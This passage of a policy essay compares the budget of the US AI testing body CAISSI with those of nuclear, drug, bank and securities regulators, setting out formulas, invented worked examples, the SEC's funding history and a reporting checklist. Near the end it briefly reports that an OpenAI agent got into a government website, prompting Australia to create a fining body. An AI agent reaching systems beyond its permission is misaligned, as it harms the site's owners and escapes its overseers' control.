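| CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute | $1.65 (10) | $2.70 (10) | $50 million (10) |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactor work | $14 (86) | | $25 million (5) |
| FDA human drugs programme | $5 (30) | $10 (37) | |
| Federal Reserve supervision, eight largest banks | $0.10–1.67 (0.6–10) | | $7–125 million (1.5–25) |

Three cells are empty because research creates little of the regulators' work in nuclear power and banking, and because the FDA assigns its reviewers to applications. The table omits columns for capital expenditure, because both developers rent most of their computing power, and for expected harm, because estimates of AI risk cover the whole industry.

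Relative to industry revenue, CAISSI's budget is 86 times smaller than the nuclear regulator's, but per firm it is only five times smaller. Compared with the drug regulator's budget, it is about 30 times smaller relative to revenue and 37 times smaller relative to research. Compared with bank regulators' budgets, it ranges from ten times smaller to slightly larger relative to revenue. The tenfold gap is the fairer comparison, because CAISSI's budget includes its shared work and the lower figure for bank regulators leaves such work out.

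Adding the British institute reverses the per-firm ranking. Together, the two AI bodies have twice as much money per firm as the nuclear regulator, but about a ninth as much relative to industry revenue.

### Why company size moves the ranking

AI's relative standing is its capacity ratio divided by the comparison industry's. Let $b$ be the regulator's budget, $R$ the industry's revenue and $n$ its number of firms, with $A$ for AI and $C$ for the comparison industry. Then

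$$\underbrace{\frac{b_A/n_A}{b_C/n_C}}_{\text{standing per firm}}=\underbrace{\frac{b_A/R_A}{b_C/R_C}}_{\text{standing by revenue}}\times\frac{R_A/n_A}{R_C/n_C}.$$

Switching from revenue to firm count therefore multiplies CAISSI's ratio, relative to another regulator's, by the average revenue of an AI developer divided by the average revenue of a firm in the other industry. The two developers average $30 billion and nuclear operators about $1.75 billion, so the multiplier is 17, and CAISSI's ratio rises from 1/86 of the nuclear regulator's to 1/5. The eight banks average $75 billion, so the multiplier is 0.4, and the comparison with banking is worse for CAISSI per firm than per dollar of revenue.

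The last term contains no budgets, so a writer who switches the denominator from revenue to number of firms can change AI's position a great deal without adding any information about its regulator. If both developers tripled their revenue next year, CAISSI's budget per dollar of revenue would fall to about 1/260 of the nuclear regulator's, while its budget per firm would stay at one-fifth.

The definition of a firm matters for the same reason. Counting reactors instead of their operators would put CAISSI almost level with the nuclear regulator.

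The identity also works with dollars of research spending in place of the number of firms. The developers earn $1.62 for each dollar they spend on research and drug companies earn $2, so CAISSI's standing against the FDA falls by about a fifth. Part of that difference comes from comparing American drug sales with worldwide drug research.

### What another dollar would do

A capacity ratio doesn't show how much harm another dollar would prevent. To work that out, let $H$ be the stakes, meaning the expected harm per year without a regulator, $B$ the regulator's budget and $W$ its workload. Coverage is $B/W$, and $f(B/W)$ is the share of the harm that the regulator prevents at that coverage. Then

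$$\text{harm avoided}=H\,f\!\left(\frac{B}{W}\right),\qquad \text{value of the next dollar}=\frac{H}{W}\,f'\!\left(\frac{B}{W}\right).$$

If a regulator does its most useful work first, $f$ rises quickly at low coverage and then flattens. The next dollar is then worth more when the stakes are high and when coverage is low, so an analyst needs to know the stakes and the coverage separately.

The table shows two invented industries where $f$ is coverage divided by one plus coverage. Workload is in dollars, scaled so that a budget equal to the workload prevents half the harm.

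| | Industry X | Industry Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per year without a regulator | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Workload | $100 million | $100 million |
| Regulator's budget | $25 million | $300 million |
| Coverage | 0.25 | 3 |
| Share of harm prevented | 20% | 75% |
| Harm prevented by the next dollar | $6.40 | $6.25 |
| Harm per dollar of budget | $40 | $33 |

X has a thinly spread regulator and modest stakes, while Y has a well-staffed regulator and ten times the stakes. An extra dollar does almost equal good in either, but someone who looked only at coverage would give all the new money to X, and someone who looked only at stakes would give it all to Y.

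The last row of the table comes close to the right answer because harm per dollar of budget already includes the stakes. An analyst whose ratio already includes expected harm should therefore leave out the importance weighting that the three-factor formula for choosing causes seems to require. Treating the figure as a measure of neglectedness and then multiplying it by importance would count the stakes twice and make Y look more than eight times as good a use of money as X.

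If $f$ rises with the logarithm of coverage, the value of the next dollar is proportional to $H/B$ and doesn't depend on workload. But nobody has measured $f$ for an AI regulator, and returns may not diminish at the start. An office that hasn't built its tests yet can spend its first few million dollars before it prevents any harm. In that case, low coverage doesn't reliably indicate that a small budget increase would help, although a large one still might.

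Legal powers also change $f$. Jackson and Roe point out that a lean regulator can be effective if it chooses its cases well and imposes severe penalties. Suppose a company would gain $50 million by skipping a safety test, and the regulator catches one offender in ten. A fine above $500 million would make skipping the test unprofitable. If the regulator had the staff to catch one in five, a fine above $250 million would be enough. CAISSI can't fine anyone, so even full coverage might prevent only a small part of the harm.

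### Matching the denominator to the question

Workload is the right denominator for judging whether a regulator can get through its work, and counting tasks is the most direct way to measure workload. Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), did this for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *SEC Operations* (2002), which compared the growth of work and staff between 1991 and 2000. The last column is calculated from the other two.

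| SEC activity | Rise in work | Rise in staff | Change in staff per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing companies' filings | 60% | 29% | −19% |
| Handling complaints and investigations | 100% | 16% | −42% |
| Supervising markets and firms | 137% | 51% | −36% |
| Reviewing investment companies' filings | 108% | 9% | −48% |
| Examining funds and advisers, by assets managed | 264% | 166% | −27% |

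Delays also increased. Enforcement cases open at the end of the year rose from 1,264 to 2,240, and one official said a fairly routine application for an exemption had taken more than a year. GAO cautioned that staff need not grow as fast as the work. It also found that the law caused some of the bottlenecks, because most new products and market innovations needed the SEC's approval.

The main difficulty with dividing by workload is that lawmakers and regulators partly decide how much work there is. They can make a regulator look better staffed by giving it less to do. CAISI's workload also depends partly on developers, who decide which models to submit. It would be better to divide its budget by the number of frontier models released than by the number it tests, because the budget per model tested would rise if a developer stopped cooperating.

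**Can the regulator match the companies it faces?** This question calls for comparing the regulator's budget with a single large company's resources. OpenAI is spending about $25 billion on research this year, 2,500 times CAISI's budget. However, a regulator needs far less money than a company if the law makes the company prove its own case. The FDA doesn't have to outspend Pfizer, because Pfizer pays for the trials and has to show that its drug works.

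Pay may be a better comparison than total budgets. In a 2001 GAO survey, current and former SEC lawyers, accountants and examiners gave pay as the main reason for leaving. The SEC's enforcement division had lost 58 experienced people the year before, and some cases waited until other staff could take them over. A regulator with a large budget but low salaries could have the same trouble keeping experienced staff.

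**Is spending in proportion to the stakes?** The denominator here is expected harm without the regulator. Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, a tiny ratio could mean that the government is ignoring a preventable disaster or that more money would achieve nothing. A break-even calculation is a better guide.

**Could the industry pay for more?** The denominator for this question is booked revenue, with profit alongside it for companies that may be losing money. But a regulator doesn't necessarily receive what its industry can pay. According to Lohse and Thomann (2014), in *Are Bad Times Good News for the Securities and Exchange Commission?*, the SEC collected more in fees than its budget every year from 1982, but could spend only what Congress allowed. In 2001 it collected $2.06 billion, nearly five times its budget of $423 million (SEC, *Budget History*, 2025), while its backlog grew.

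Investment doesn't answer any of these questions directly, but it gives early notice of how the answers may change.

### Projecting the ratio for a growing industry

An American agency starts planning its budget long before it spends the money. In a June 2026 presentation, Gates and Szakal listed the fiscal 2028 budget among NIST's next steps. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that agencies were drafting their 2028 proposals by late September. Fiscal 2028 begins in October 2027, 16 months after the June presentation, and NIST will spend the typical dollar in that budget about six months into the fiscal year.

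If revenue grows by a factor $g$ each year, a budget $B$ that is spent $L$ years after officials set it will face revenue multiplied by $g^L$:

$$\text{ratio when spent}=\frac{B}{R_0\,g^{L}},$$

where $R_0$ is yearly revenue when officials set the budget. With threefold growth and a delay of 18 months, revenue will be 5.2 times as high, so the ratio will have fallen about fivefold.

| Yearly growth in revenue | Fall in ratio after 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years |
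|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 2-fold | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 4-fold |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 5.2-fold | 9-fold |

The administration's request would nearly triple CAISSI's budget, to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The two developers' revenue could plausibly triple as well, since OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled in a year. If it did, CAISSI would have 16 cents per $1,000 of their revenue, slightly less than the 17 cents it has now. It would then be correct to report either that its budget had nearly tripled or that its budget had fallen as a share of revenue.

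A government can also use the projection to choose a budget. Matching the higher bank ratio of $1.67 would take about $100 million at today's revenue. To match it 18 months from now, the government would need $520 million if revenue tripled every year, but only $184 million if it grew 1.5-fold a year. An error in the growth forecast could leave the regulator with almost three times the intended ratio, or about a third of it. It would be sensible to budget for the slower growth and agree in advance what would trigger an increase.

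Officials should project revenue when setting a levy and workload when planning staff. If the work of year-round supervision grew with developers' revenue as it does with bank size, with an elasticity of 0.62, the same 18 months of revenue tripling annually would increase that work 2.8-fold. An office that tests models would find the number of models expected by then more useful than either figure.

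### How the SEC's budget followed scandals

A projection matters most when politicians see little reason to spend more, and the SEC's history suggests that this is often during a boom. Its budget grew from $300 million in 1995 to $377 million in 2000, or less than 5 per cent a year before inflation, during one of the largest stock market booms in American history. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and the telecoms company WorldCom in 2002, both after accounting fraud. By 2005 the budget was $913 million, 2.4 times its 2000 level. It slipped to $882 million in 2007, after the scandals had faded, and rose to $1.1 billion in 2010, after the financial crisis.

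Jackson and Roe describe the same pattern and say that Congress cut the SEC's funding when the market did well in the 1990s. The SEC's table, which begins in 1995, shows slow growth rather than a cut. The SEC Historical Society's *The Enforcement Division* calls the budgets flat and links them to opposition to regulation after the 1994 election.

Extra money for the SEC took time to arrive after the scandal. In October 2002, months after Congress passed a law against corporate fraud, the White House was still requesting $200 million less for the SEC than the law called for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Denies Stinting on SEC Funding* (2002). The White House's next budget sought a 53 per cent increase, to $841.5 million, the same newspaper reported in *Bush Seeks More Funding for SEC*. When the money arrived, the SEC couldn't use it all, and committed only $619 million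 of the $716 million it had for 2003, leaving 14 per cent unused.

Lohse and Thomann used data from 1945 to 2007 to test for a cycle. They estimated how the SEC's budget and stock market returns each depended on the previous year's budget and returns. Strong returns lowered the SEC's budget the following year, and weak returns raised it. The result held whether they used the budget alone, the budget per company listed on the New York Stock Exchange or the budget as a share of the market's value. The last version is less convincing because rising share prices automatically lower that share.

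They estimate that an unusually good year, with returns 17 percentage points higher, cuts spending per listed company by 2.5 per cent. This figure is wrong because they divided a change in a logarithm by the logarithm's level. Their equation implies a cut of about 4 per cent in the next year, which then fades by about 14 per cent a year. Over 20 years, the lost funding adds up to roughly a third of one year's budget. Market returns explain only about a fifth of the unpredictable movement in the budget over ten years.

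This cycle is a problem for anyone using an established regulator as a benchmark. An AI office funded to match the SEC of 2005 would have 2.4 times as much money as one funded to match the SEC of 2000. Neither year is obviously right, because the 2000 budget came before a series of frauds that the SEC failed to prevent, and the 2005 budget was partly a reaction to them. Lohse and Thomann also cite research finding that corporate fraud is more common in booms, when the regulator has the least money. Averaging the benchmark over a full boom and bust would reduce the problem.

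AI oversight may be developing in a similar way. Australia announced a body with power to fine AI companies after an OpenAI agent got into a government website. One case is weak evidence of a cycle, but someone planning an AI regulator's budget should allow for years of slow growth followed by a sudden increase that the regulator can't spend quickly. The SEC may be entering another period of tight budgets. The administration asked for $2.08 billion for fiscal 2027, compared with $2.2 billion in actual spending in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026).

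### Reporting on an industry with a few large firms

Lohse and Thomann divide the SEC's budget by the number of listed companies because they expect two companies worth $1 billion each to create more work than one worth $2 billion. With the bank elasticity of 0.62, the two companies would create 30 per cent more work. For a concentrated industry like AI, it is therefore worth adjusting the workload for firms' sizes and reporting the stakes per firm beside it.

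With this elasticity, the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic put CAISSI's coverage 29 times below the nuclear regulator's. The gap ranges from 22 to 76 times across the bank estimates of the elasticity, which run from 0.52 to 0.96. These estimates may be wrong for AI, but CAISSI is behind the nuclear regulator at any value from zero to one, because it is behind both per firm and relative to revenue. The comparison with the Fed is less clear, since at 0.62 CAISSI's coverage is 14 times lower on the fuller bank figure but slightly higher if only the staff assigned to each bank count.

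The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk implies $175 billion of expected harm a year. Dividing that equally among five leading developers gives stakes of $35 billion per firm. A nuclear operator averages a little under $1 billion, even on the high assumption that each reactor would have a severe accident once every 1,000 years without regulation. On Yann LeCun's much lower estimate of AI risk, a developer's stakes are about the same as that operator's. The equal split is crude because the most capable model may account for most of the danger.

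Suppose ten equal developers merged into five, with no change in total revenue or risk. At an elasticity of 0.62, their regulator would have 23 per cent less work, so the same budget would give 30 per cent better coverage. But the risk at each company would double, and so would the harm from overlooking a problem there. If the regulator reported only its coverage, it would seem to have improved, although its budget and the total risk had not changed.

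Stating the gap in coverage and the gap in stakes per firm separately is clearer than multiplying them. The product would not give the value of another dollar, because that value also depends on how quickly returns diminish.

### A reporting checklist

Anyone publishing a capacity ratio for AI should include:

- **The question:** whether the ratio is about workload, matching companies' resources, stakes or ability to pay.
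- **The numerator:** which body, year and function it covers, whether the money is enacted or only requested, and what the body can order companies to do.
- **The denominator:** which companies and territory it covers, and whether revenue is booked or a run rate.
- **A second denominator:** the same comparison with another reasonable choice, and revenue per firm in both industries.
- **The spending date:** the ratio when the money will be spent, at a high and a low growth rate.
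- **Coverage and stakes:** both figures, stated separately.
- **Missing figures:** any comparison that can't be made, and why.

The numerator needs a date because an agency's capacity can change while its budget stays the same. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Their departure would matter in an office that can probably afford only a few dozen people, even if its $10 million budget didn't change.

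A writer who wants a particular result can choose a ratio that supports it without using a false number. Relative to capital expenditure, the American nuclear regulator is about 7,000 times better funded than CAISSI. Per firm, it has half as much money as CAISSI and the British institute combined. Both comparisons use the same budget for the nuclear regulator.

Some signs of a cherry-picked denominator are easy to spot. A writer may measure AI by its latest run rate and the comparison industry by booked revenue, or divide one country's budget by worldwide sales. A writer asking whether inspectors can cope with their work may divide by investment without explaining what investment has to do with inspections. Others count firms using a threshold without justifying it, or take the benchmark from a year just after a scandal. A writer may also use revenue one year and the number of firms the next,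 when revenue has tripled and the number of firms hasn't changed.
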